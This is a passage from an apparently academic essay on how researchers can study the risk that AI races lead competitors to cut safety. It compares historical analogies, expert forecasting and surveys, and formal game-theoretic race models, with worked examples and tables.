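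Histories of technology races may have the same bias, because disasters attract more attention than races in which engineers took their time. Suppose there have been 20 races, and competitors cut safety in 8 of them. Historians have written about 4 of those 8 but only 1 of the other 12. Someone who relies on their books will find safety cuts in four races out of five, although the true rate is 40 per cent. A larger sample with the same bias would make the wrong answer look more certain. With ten times as many races, the reader would find safety cuts in 40 out of 50, and the confidence interval would shrink to between about two thirds and nine tenths, which excludes the true rate.

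Choosing a case for its outcome is a problem only if the researcher wants to know how common that outcome is. Hatz's review, for example, excluded works that made no recommendations for AI governance or risk reduction. The 43 works it includes therefore show how scholars use nuclear history, but not how many examined that history and found nothing to recommend.

### How people choose a precedent

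Policymakers use historical analogies whether or not researchers approve. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions to escalate the war in Vietnam in 1965. He found that policymakers tend to pick analogies by surface likeness and keep using them when others point out important differences. The most influential comparison in 1965 was with Korea, another Asian country divided between a communist north and a non-communist south. President Johnson escalated the war over the objections of George Ball, the under secretary of state, who argued that South Korea had had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, while South Vietnam had a weak government and faced an insurgency.

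The same kind of mistake is easy to make about AI, because two great powers competing for a powerful technology look like the Cold War. Hatz reports that scholars tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, though not for competition over military AI. But Hatz defends comparisons with nuclear weapons, arguing that much of their value does not depend on a close resemblance. People can use them to find concepts, warn against repeating past mistakes and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. In 2025, for example, Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the idea of mutual assured destruction, suggesting that a state might hold back from seeking dominance through AI if rivals could attack the infrastructure it depended on.

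This is a good defence of nuclear history as a source of ideas, but it has to meet a stricter standard to count as evidence. The Cold War is a reason to expect the threat of sabotage to deter states only if an AI race shares the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Likewise, the failure of the Baruch Plan is a reason to avoid a similar plan for AI only if something that caused the failure is present again.

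### A weapon, a general-purpose technology or neither

The choice of reference class can determine much of a forecast before anyone looks at AI itself. Someone who compares AI with the atomic bomb will expect a few states to compete for a sudden and possibly decisive advantage, while someone who compares it with electricity, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, will expect many countries to benefit gradually. *Engines of Power* (2021) treats electricity as a precedent for AI's effects on armed forces, so the choice is not simply between military and civilian uses.

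Zaidi and Dafoe list several differences between AI and early nuclear technology. Private companies lead AI development, and governments may try to control AI before its dangers are as visible as those of the atomic bomb were after Hiroshima. They also note that extra nuclear weapons add little strategic value once a state is sure it can retaliate after an attack, but they see no obvious point at which further progress in AI would stop being valuable. If mutual vulnerability made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible, and rivals in AI never reach a comparable position, they may never have the same reason to agree.

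AI may also fit neither class. In the roundtable on Ding's book, Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI is unique, because it replaces workers at an accelerated rate and could spread by replicating itself. If AI systems could do much of the work of adopting AI, the slow spread of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI will spread.

A single label for AI may not serve every purpose, because AI could resemble electricity in its effect on productivity and a weapon in its effect on a crisis. Researchers could instead ask which features of a technology race lead competitors to cut safety. Likely candidates include how close the rivals are, how much they expect to gain from being first, and whether outsiders can see what they are doing. To test these, researchers would need to define a technology race in advance and list every case that fits, including the uneventful ones. One group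 could then record the features of each race while another, working separately, recorded whether competitors cut safety. Whether AI is classed as a weapon or a general-purpose technology would matter a great deal for this question if close rivals cut safety more often than distant ones only in races for weapons, and less if they also did so in races for general-purpose technologies.

Evidence from AI itself could also help. Researchers can measure how quickly followers match the leading systems, and whether a country that is briefly ahead turns its lead into a lasting economic or military advantage. Large and lasting gains from short leads would count against the comparison with electricity. If the gains went mainly to countries that adopted AI widely, Ding's theory would look stronger. Laboratories and governments could also record why they shortened or postponed safety tests, so that later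 researchers would not have to reconstruct the reasons from one side's archives. None of this would rule out a later change, since AI could spread like electricity for years and then give a decisive advantage to the first state to reach some higher level of capability.

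## Whether expert forecasts can stand in for data

Researchers who cannot learn enough from past races can ask AI experts what they expect. Expert elicitation collects these judgements in a structured way, usually as probabilities, and so produces numbers for events that have never happened. Political scientists had good reason to distrust such numbers, because a study of nearly twenty years had found political experts to be poor forecasters, though later forecasting tournaments gave them reason to reconsider.

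### Keeping score on political experts

Tetlock began running forecasting contests in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005. Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment* that each expert rated three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, on a scale from 0 to 10. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that the 284 participants made about 29,000 predictions. WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a total above 82,000, perhaps by counting each of the three ratings separately.

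Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and discrimination. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 10 per cent likely happen about 10 per cent of the time. A forecaster discriminates well if they give high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that do not. Someone who always forecasts the long-run average may be perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts do not help anyone distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

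The experts did little better than if they had given each of the three outcomes a one-in-three chance. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but neither long experience nor answering questions in their own field made them more accurate. They were also overconfident. In a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events the experts were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time.

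Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's terms, using "hedgehogs" for experts who apply one big idea to everything and "foxes" for those who piece together many small ideas. When a result surprised them, foxes changed their minds by about 59 per cent of the amount that their own stated odds required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. According to *Foxes vs Hedgehogs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, hedgehogs even did worse in their own field than outside it. This is a warning to both sides of the dispute over AI, because "whoever leads in AI will dominate the world" and "AI will spread like electricity" are each one big idea.

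Tetlock had to score experts because they rarely conceded a mistake. In *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of his 2005 book, he describes supporters of the Iraq invasion who had predicted that troops would find weapons of mass destruction. Some said the weapons would still turn up, and others said Iraq had moved them to Syria. Someone who predicts that an AI catastrophe will come "eventually" can likewise always ask for more time, and so can someone who says AI's large effects are decades away.

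One limit of Tetlock's study was that he promised the experts anonymity to secure their cooperation, so they had little to gain from forecasting well. He also thinks political experts are very good at posing questions and imagining possible futures, which is mostly what early research on AI governance required.

### The Brier score and the Good Judgment Project

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the joint chiefs of staff whether a planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs would work. They put its chances at roughly 30 per cent but wrote that it had "a fair chance of success", which Kennedy apparently took to mean better odds. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, use the story to argue that analysts should state numbers, which also make it possible to score their forecasts.

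The usual measure is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability of each outcome and what happened, counting 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. Mellers and colleagues take the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gave him a 60 per cent chance of staying and a 40 per cent chance of going. He stayed, so the score is

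(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

If he had gone, the score would have been (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Some researchers count only one of the two terms, which halves every score.

Forecasters do best under this rule by saying what they believe. Someone who thinks Assad has a 60 per cent chance of staying can expect a score of 0.48 if they say so. If they say 90 per cent instead, they will score better when he stays but much worse when he goes, and their expected score worsens to 0.66.

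From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the American intelligence community, used Brier scores to judge a tournament among five university teams. The questions, more than 500 of them, ranged from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which collected over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Its best method for combining them scored 60 per cent better than the simple average of forecasts from untrained volunteers working alone.

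The project also ran experiments of a kind that causal empiricists would recognise, randomly assigning volunteers to work alone or in teams, and with or without training in probability. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by about 10 per cent. Each year the project put its top 2 per cent, the superforecasters, into elite teams. Their results did not slip back towards the average the following year, as they should have if the superforecasters had merely been lucky. Their mean Brier score was 0.093, about half that of untrained individuals.

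To test whether the precise figures carried information, Mellers and colleagues rounded each forecast to one of seven levels, as American intelligence analysts do. Rounding raised the superforecasters' mean error by 6 or 10 per cent, depending on the spacing of the levels. Precise probabilities about political events are therefore not always false precision, at least when they come from the best forecasters.

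These results count against the pessimistic reading of Tetlock's first study, but only for short-range questions whose answers are fairly uncertain. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, most questions concerned events between a month and a year away. The organisers also chose questions for which a reasonable forecast would lie between 10 and 90 per cent. A race to transformative AI is probably more than a year away, and many of the outcomes people fear from it are much less likely than 10 per cent.

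### Turning many forecasts into one

Anyone who surveys a panel of experts needs a rule for combining their answers, and the choice of rule matters most when the experts disagree widely. If three experts put the chance of a disaster at 1, 5 and 40 per cent, the median is 5 per cent, but the mean is about 15 per cent because the highest answer pulls it up. A third method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), and takes the geometric mean. Here the odds are 0.010, 0.053 and 0.667, and the cube root of their product is 0.071, which corresponds to a probability of 6.6 per cent.

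The Good Judgment Project combined odds in this way and then raised the result to a power. A power above 1 moves the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100 per cent, on the theory that forecasters who lean the same way for partly different reasons know more together than their average reflects. With a power of 1.5, the three experts' combined forecast falls to 1.8 per cent. The same three forecasts can therefore yield anything from about 2 to 15 per cent, depending on how they are combined.

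The tournament team could estimate which power worked best once the answers were known. Nobody can do the same for forecasts of extinction from AI, because there is no set of past extinctions from which to estimate it.

### Why a forecast for 2100 can't be scored in time

Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can't be scored as correct or incorrect for more than seventy years, and no one will be left to score them if extinction happens. Survival would also be weak evidence about which forecasters to trust. Suppose a historian in 2100 starts with equal trust in two forecasters, one who gave extinction from AI a 3 per cent chance and another who gave it 0.38 per cent. Their forecasts gave survival a 97 per cent and a 99.62 per cent chance respectively, so humanity's survival should lower the historian's trust in the first forecaster only from 50 per cent to 49.3 per cent.

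Forecasts about future AI risks cannot be scored yet, so researchers score people on questions that resolve soon and hope that the skill carries over. The assumption that it does is a claim about external validity, and it needs evidence like any other claim.

### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers mostly don't score forecasts and rely instead on the respondents' knowledge of the field. The longest-running series began in 2016, when Katja Grace, Dafoe and their co-authors contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 352 replies, a response rate of 21 per cent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the third round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023.

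Respondents in each round forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Some forecast when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The two dates should be about the same, since an occupation is more or less a set of tasks. The table shows the years in which the combined forecasts reached a 50 per cent probability.

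| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap is so large. Only the question about tasks includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations follows several about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions were to ignore this.

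A second comparison is cleaner because Grace and colleagues assigned the wording at random. They gave half the respondents a probability and asked by what year machine intelligence would be that likely. They gave the other half a year and asked how likely machine intelligence would be by then. In 2023 the first group's answers put the 50 per cent point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The difference is a well-identified causal effect of the question's form on the forecast. Grace and colleagues could not say which form was more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

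Definitions also vary between surveys. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, required machines to do only 90 per cent of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Differences between its dates and those of Grace and colleagues may therefore reflect the change in definition rather than a change in expert opinion.

The latest round of the survey was published in September 2026, but researchers answered it in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the survey team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence has moved 19 years closer since 2016, but asking about occupations instead of tasks still changes the forecast by 56 years.

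Respondents in the same round estimated how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median estimate was 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent a year earlier, and the mean was 18 per cent. About a quarter gave 25 per cent or more. These figures are not directly comparable with estimates of extinction by 2100, because they include loss of power as well as extinction and the question, as Portfolio gives it, sets no date.

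Nine in ten of the people contacted did not reply, and those who did may be unusually worried or interested. Researchers at the leading AI companies may know the most about current systems, but the survey team thinks they are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the team sampled from.

Grace and colleagues caution that AI researchers are well placed to make educated guesses but may lack general forecasting skill, or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI. The second limitation matters more for political questions, because training neural networks gives a person no special insight into whether two governments would cut safety work in an AI race.

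### Superforecasters against specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to find out whether subject knowledge or forecasting skill was the better guide. There were 169 participants. A later count by the institute gives 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, although an earlier post reverses these numbers. Only some of the experts specialized in AI, while others worked on pandemics, nuclear war or climate change.

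The participants answered 172 questions in a four-stage process, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for writing arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Even so, the AI experts' final median forecast of the probability of extinction from AI was 3 per cent, while the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

The gap between the superforecasters and the specialists persisted through months of argument, even with a reward for persuasion. This suggests that the two groups began from different assumptions about how to judge an event with no precedent, since the gap should have narrowed if one side had simply known facts that the other lacked. The superforecasters usually start from past frequencies, which has worked well on ordinary political questions but may mislead them if AI breaks the pattern. The specialists may see such a break coming, or they may have chosen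 their field because they already feared one, and more argument of the same kind is unlikely to show which.

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, based on the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

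| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of these four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results mostly reflect the same surprise, that language models improved faster than expected, so together they provide little more evidence than a single question would. If the questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour.

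Experts and superforecasters both overestimated progress in green technology, but the experts' median forecasts were further off on the cost of hydrogen and on the capture of carbon dioxide from the air. These errors offset the experts' advantage on other questions, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. This weakens one reason Narayanan and Kapoor gave for preferring the superforecasters' estimate of extinction risk, which was that subject experts generally forecast worse.

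The typical participant in either group did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend. The Institute points out that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical participant's, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend.

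The most important result for AI risk is that the Institute found correlations close to zero between short-term accuracy and beliefs about risks by 2100. If accurate short-term forecasters had tended towards one view of the long-term danger, readers would have had a reason to trust that view. Without such a pattern, nobody can yet use the tournament to choose between the estimates of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent. Forecasting skill may still be relevant to long-term risk, since 38 questions measure skill only roughly.

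### Newer forecasts of AI progress

In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began a longer project, a panel of 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy who answer new questions roughly every month. According to Insider.gr's Greek account of a Bloomberg article, the Institute also questions experienced forecasters and members of the public, and measures the accuracy of their predictions over time. These accuracy records could show which respondents deserve more trust, at least on questions that resolve within a few years.

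Since both groups in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, readers have some reason to expect AI capabilities to arrive sooner than experts forecast. This doesn't justify raising experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe by the same proportion, because the danger also depends on how companies and governments respond.

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote AI 2027, surveyed forecasters about what would happen during 2025. Its *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that the combined forecast was about right on benchmarks and too low on revenue. The respondents were not typical. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave it more than a 10 per cent chance of leading to an outcome as bad as extinction. Though accurate on benchmarks, this group overestimated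 how much the public would care about AI, the most political item in the survey.

### What 272 experts said about 24 risks

In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in three rounds between September and November 2025. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

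On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as they were. One of the 18, which the study calls competitive dynamics, is close to the question that divides political scientists. It is a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems because they are in a hurry. The experts put its chance of causing a catastrophe at 16.6 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 12.0 to 21.6).

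The interval of 12 to 22 per cent shows how much the average might have changed with a different draw of similar experts. It would shrink if Saeri and colleagues recruited more experts, even if they were all wrong, so it does not mean that the true risk probably lies in that range. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies.

Combining the risk estimates is no safer. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85 per cent. If the risks were all descriptions of the same disaster, the chance would be no higher than the largest estimate for any single risk, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against the first calculation because they did not ask about the risks jointly and expect them to be correlated.

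When they asked the experts to imagine that governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7 per cent. No comparison of treated and untreated cases supports the causal claim that precautions would remove more than half the danger, though a government might read the lower estimate that way. They also deliberately left the precautions vague, so one expert may have pictured inspections and another a liability law.

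Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people to take their survey, either directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed it. Other participants came through professional networks or volunteered on a public form. The researchers acknowledge that experts who volunteer may be more worried than their colleagues, and that people may be especially worried about the risks they specialise in. Self-selection could have a large effect. If half of all qualified experts were worried and they were twice as likely to take part as the rest, two thirds of the panel would be worried. The participants were also specialists in AI risk with no record of accurate forecasting, and earlier research has found that such specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

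The study is still useful. It clearly shows what a large group of specialists fears and whom they hold responsible, and a regulator could reasonably use its ranking to decide what to investigate first. The ranking is probably more reliable than the probabilities, since a general tendency to worry would raise all the estimates together. But the ranking would not correct for experts who each exaggerate the risks in their own speciality.

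### Forecasts that could settle more

Beliefs are worth measuring in their own right, because officials who think a race is decisive may act on that view even if it is wrong. But the large surveys cover AI researchers, risk specialists and superforecasters. Regularly surveying the people who advise governments on AI would provide better evidence of how a race might begin, although officials may be reluctant to answer candidly.

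To find out whether forecasts can replace missing data on political behaviour, researchers need questions about that behaviour that resolve within a year or two. They could ask whether a leading developer will shorten its safety tests after a rival releases a stronger model, or whether a government will delay a military system after a failed test. Suppose one group of forecasters expects developers to shorten their tests after half of such releases, and another group expects this after a fifth. If developers shorten their tests after five of the next ten releases, a reader who trusted both groups equally should now think the first group is right with about 90 per cent probability, as long as the ten cases are independent. Ten ordinary events like these could distinguish between the two groups far better than humanity's survival to 2100 could.

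The organisers would have to fix the definitions in advance, since companies do not always reveal how long they test. They should also compare the forecasters with simple rules such as "nothing changes", randomly vary the question's wording, and follow up a random sample of nonrespondents. If answers changed greatly with the wording, or if those who answered only after the follow-up were much less worried, readers would know how far to discount the headline figure.

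The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1 per cent and the experts at 9 per cent. If he has, the result will clearly favour the experts, but if he hasn't, it will barely favour the superforecasters. The Institute also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views of long-term risk from those who forecast badly. A clear link would be the first real evidence for preferring one group's estimate of catastrophe.

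Even then, someone would have to assume that people who correctly predict delayed safety tests can also judge the chance of a disaster on a scale nobody has seen. Insider.gr reported that in late spring 2026 the Institute asked its panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of the world's population. Good scores on smaller questions would make the panel's answer more credible, but they would not show whether the right figure was 1 per cent or 5.

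## What a formal model of a race can show

Historians need past events to study, and forecasters need them to build a track record. A researcher can work without past events by building a formal model, which is a mathematical description of actors, their choices and their payoffs. She states her assumptions and deduces what follows, even if the situation has never arisen. Political scientists already respect the method, which Fearon used to make sense of data on threats to defend allies. Forward-looking researchers can therefore use it to study an AI race in a way that many of their colleagues accept as rigorous.

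### How much safety competitors choose

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. Each also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety trades off against performance, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

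A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins with a safe AI and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. Every team gets 0 after a disaster. At e = 0 a team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The size of μ determines how much ability matters compared with carelessness. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, which seldom changes who wins if μ is 10. But if μ is 0.5, a team with no precautions beats any fully careful rival, no matter how able that rival is.

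In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to AI researchers who knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Since all the teams are in the same position, we look for a Nash equilibrium, here a level of safety that no team would want to leave if the others kept to it. Suppose every team has chosen safety level s, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

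1. The cut changes the winner only if the best rival was ahead by less than ε. With two teams the probability of this is about ε/μ, and it turns out to be the same for any number of teams.
2. Winning in such a case gives the team an expected payoff of s, where it would otherwise have had s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the expected gain from the cut is ε × se/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to be safe. The expected loss is ε/n.

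The team has no reason to change its safety when the gain equals the loss, so se/μ = 1/n. This gives

s = μ/(ne)

which is the formula Armstrong and colleagues report. Safety cannot exceed 1, so teams take full precautions whenever μ is at least ne.

With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5 and four teams each choose 0.25, so the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent. A team in a crowded race expects to win less often, so it has less reason to ensure that its victory would be safe, while the gain from a small cut in safety stays the same. These percentages depend entirely on the chosen values; with two teams, for example, doubling μ would remove the risk.

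### When knowledge about rivals is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues then let teams learn their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams.

| What each team knows | e = 1, μ = 2 | e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 78% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is, so the danger is that a weak team wins. When teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Close races are therefore the dangerous ones, and a leader with an equal rival takes no precautions at all.

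Armstrong and colleagues summarise their result by warning that danger rises the more teams know about one another and about themselves. The first column fits that summary, but the second does not, because there it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. They acknowledge this exception, which arises when both μ and e are low. It is never more dangerous for teams to know no one's capability, including their own, than to know only their own or everyone's.

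Adding competitors can also either raise or lower the risk, depending on μ. Suppose e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent. If μ is 5, the same change lowers it from 3 to 1.3 per cent, because the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a state whose score is d higher than its rival's wins with probability

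1/(1 + exp(−m × d))

The parameter m, called decisiveness, measures how reliably the leader wins. A competitor with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, and 73 per cent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the earlier one.

A version of the earlier derivation shows what this changes. If two states know they are equally capable, cutting safety by ε raises a state's chance of winning by about mε/4. Each extra win is again worth se, and the loss is ε/2, so safety settles at 2/(me), with a maximum of 1. If e is 0.9 and m is 10, the states choose a safety level of 0.22. If m is 2, they take full precautions despite being equally capable, because luck matters so much that a small cut in safety would gain them little.

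Information about rivals therefore leads some states to compete less, because they learn that they are far apart, and others to cut safety, because they learn that they are close. In a simulation with μ at 1.44 and e at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that. The advice to a government thus changes from secrecy to disclosure as m falls, even though the states are just as hostile.

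Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with four historical episodes, including the missile gap and the space race. Each episode represents a different combination of secrecy and distance between rivals, and one episode per combination is too few to test the model.

They also consider races in which the loser's tests can cause a disaster too. When e is 1, neither state knows its own or the other's capability, and both affect safety equally, each chooses half the safety it would have chosen if only the winner's mattered, unless that was already the maximum. Caution still sets a state back just as much in the race, but has less influence over whether a disaster occurs. This version seems closer to AI, since several developers test powerful systems before anyone could be said to have won.

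### How safety research can raise the risk

In both of these models, states choose their level of safety once and cannot wait to learn more. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), two states instead decide in each period whether to deploy a technology or keep studying it. A state's knowledge can rise through three levels. At the first two, it can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or it may be able to choose a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At the third, the technology is safe. States are tempted to deploy early because they fear that their rival will win first.

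Research that makes the most powerful version safer reduces the chance of disaster each time a state deploys that version, but it can also lead states to deploy it when they would otherwise have waited or used a weaker one. Stafford and colleagues call this second effect risk compensation.

In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is ahead. If the most powerful version has a 21 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the states can settle on a cautious pattern in which neither deploys an imperfect version while one is ahead. If they draw level, both use the weaker version, which has a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The overall risk of the race is roughly 4 per cent. If safety research reduces the 21 per cent to 16, caution is no longer an equilibrium, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at once, and the overall risk rises to about 17 per cent. Even reducing the risk from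 the most powerful version to just above 5 per cent, the lowest value the example allows, would leave the race slightly more dangerous than before the research.

Safety research does this harm when states are holding back because of the danger and the research removes just enough of it to change their minds. If enmity is high, however, states may already be deploying their most powerful versions, so making those versions safer reduces the overall risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share safety results until the improvement is large, or work on making a weaker version safer so that states prefer it.

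A related model gives less reason to worry. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes an interactive version of a safety-performance model by Trager, Dafoe and three others. Safety breakthroughs can fail there too, because companies may use the extra safety to take more risks and end up as dangerous as before. But total risk rises only if the improvement applies at every level of performance and a particular formula decides the winner, which Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely in practice. The conclusion that companies offset part of a safety gain by taking more risks is therefore more robust than the conclusion that the gain increases total risk.

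Stafford and colleagues also reverse the conclusion about close races. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, the leader becomes less safe as its lead shrinks. According to the abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the shared risk can instead fall when a laggard catches up, if the rivals are highly adversarial and the laggard was not far behind. While it is still behind, such a state may gamble on a technology it barely understands, but once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

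The conclusion reverses because Stafford and colleagues assume that states learn how to make a given level of performance safer as their knowledge grows, whereas Armstrong and colleagues treat capability only as a head start. If research that makes AI more powerful teaches developers little about controlling it, Armstrong and colleagues' conclusion about close races is the better guide.

States might also be able to bargain their way out of a race, an option the simpler race models leave out. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, analyse a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer because both sides do better by keeping it.

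### Claims without probabilities

A modeller can claim, for example, that if small leads usually decide the race and losing is almost as bad as a disaster, then publishing rivals' capabilities raises the risk of a disaster. Anyone who accepts the rest of the model has to accept this. But the deduction does not show whether small leads are decisive in AI, so it cannot establish how probable a disaster is. That would require estimates of the model's parameters, which, without data, would again have to come from expert judgement.

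The claim can still help a government decide what to investigate. Suppose disclosure would raise the risk by 10 percentage points in a decisive race and lower it by 5 points in an indecisive one. Disclosure then raises the risk overall only if the race has more than a one-in-three chance of being decisive. The figures are invented, but they show why officials should investigate how likely the race is to be decisive before they argue about openness in general.

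An empiricist can object that a modeller with enough free parameters can produce any result. In the two-team formula, changing μ and e alone can produce any risk from 0 to almost 100 per cent. Changing the model's structure has even larger effects. If safety helped developers to win, as Narayanan and Kapoor think it did in self-driving cars, a team's score would be c + s rather than c − s, and every team would choose full safety.

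In all three race models, lower enmity never raises the risk. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Trager co-wrote two of the models and Emery-Xu and colleagues generalised the third. The conclusion is also close to an assumption, since enmity (e) is defined as the cost of losing to a rival, and that cost is the reason to cut safety.

*Modernizing Political Science* (Clarke and Primo, 2007) offers a different reply to the empiricist, arguing that a model, like a map, is neither true nor false but useful for some purposes and useless for others. An LSE review of their later book, *A Model Discipline* (2012), notes that an underground map, a motorway map and a local street map can all represent the same city. Pepinsky, the partisan of the credibility revolution, recommended the book and summed up its lesson in *Models Apply Here* (2012) as "Models are objects, not claims."

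Clarke and Primo criticised political science for valuing models mainly as sources of testable predictions. The *American Journal of Political Science* had decided to publish formal theory only when data analysis accompanied it, but later retracted the decision. Clarke and Primo think testing a model's predictions reveals little about the model. If its assumptions are true, the predictions that follow from them must also be true, so there is nothing to test. If the assumptions are false, as modellers usually know they are, the predictions may still be right or wrong.

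Clarke and Primo list five uses for models, of which prediction is only one. Others include exploring causes through "what-if" questions and producing unexpected conclusions. The standard model of two-party elections, for example, implies that both parties will adopt the median voter's views. Parties usually don't, but political scientists have still learned a great deal from the model. They point out that a model built for what-if questions can hardly be judged by how well it predicts, because the situation it describes has not occurred.

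This is a good defence of *Racing to the Precipice* as a way to discover that information might be dangerous, but it does not justify using the model to advise a government on whether to publish what it knows. An underground map can distort distances and still be useful, but it must put the stations in the right order. Similarly, a model used to decide about disclosure must be right about whether m is high or low, or the government will get bad advice. Clarke and Primo themselves ask researchers to show that a model resembles the world in the respects that matter for its purpose, so policy advice still needs evidence, though only about a few specific features of the race.

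### Measurements that would narrow the models

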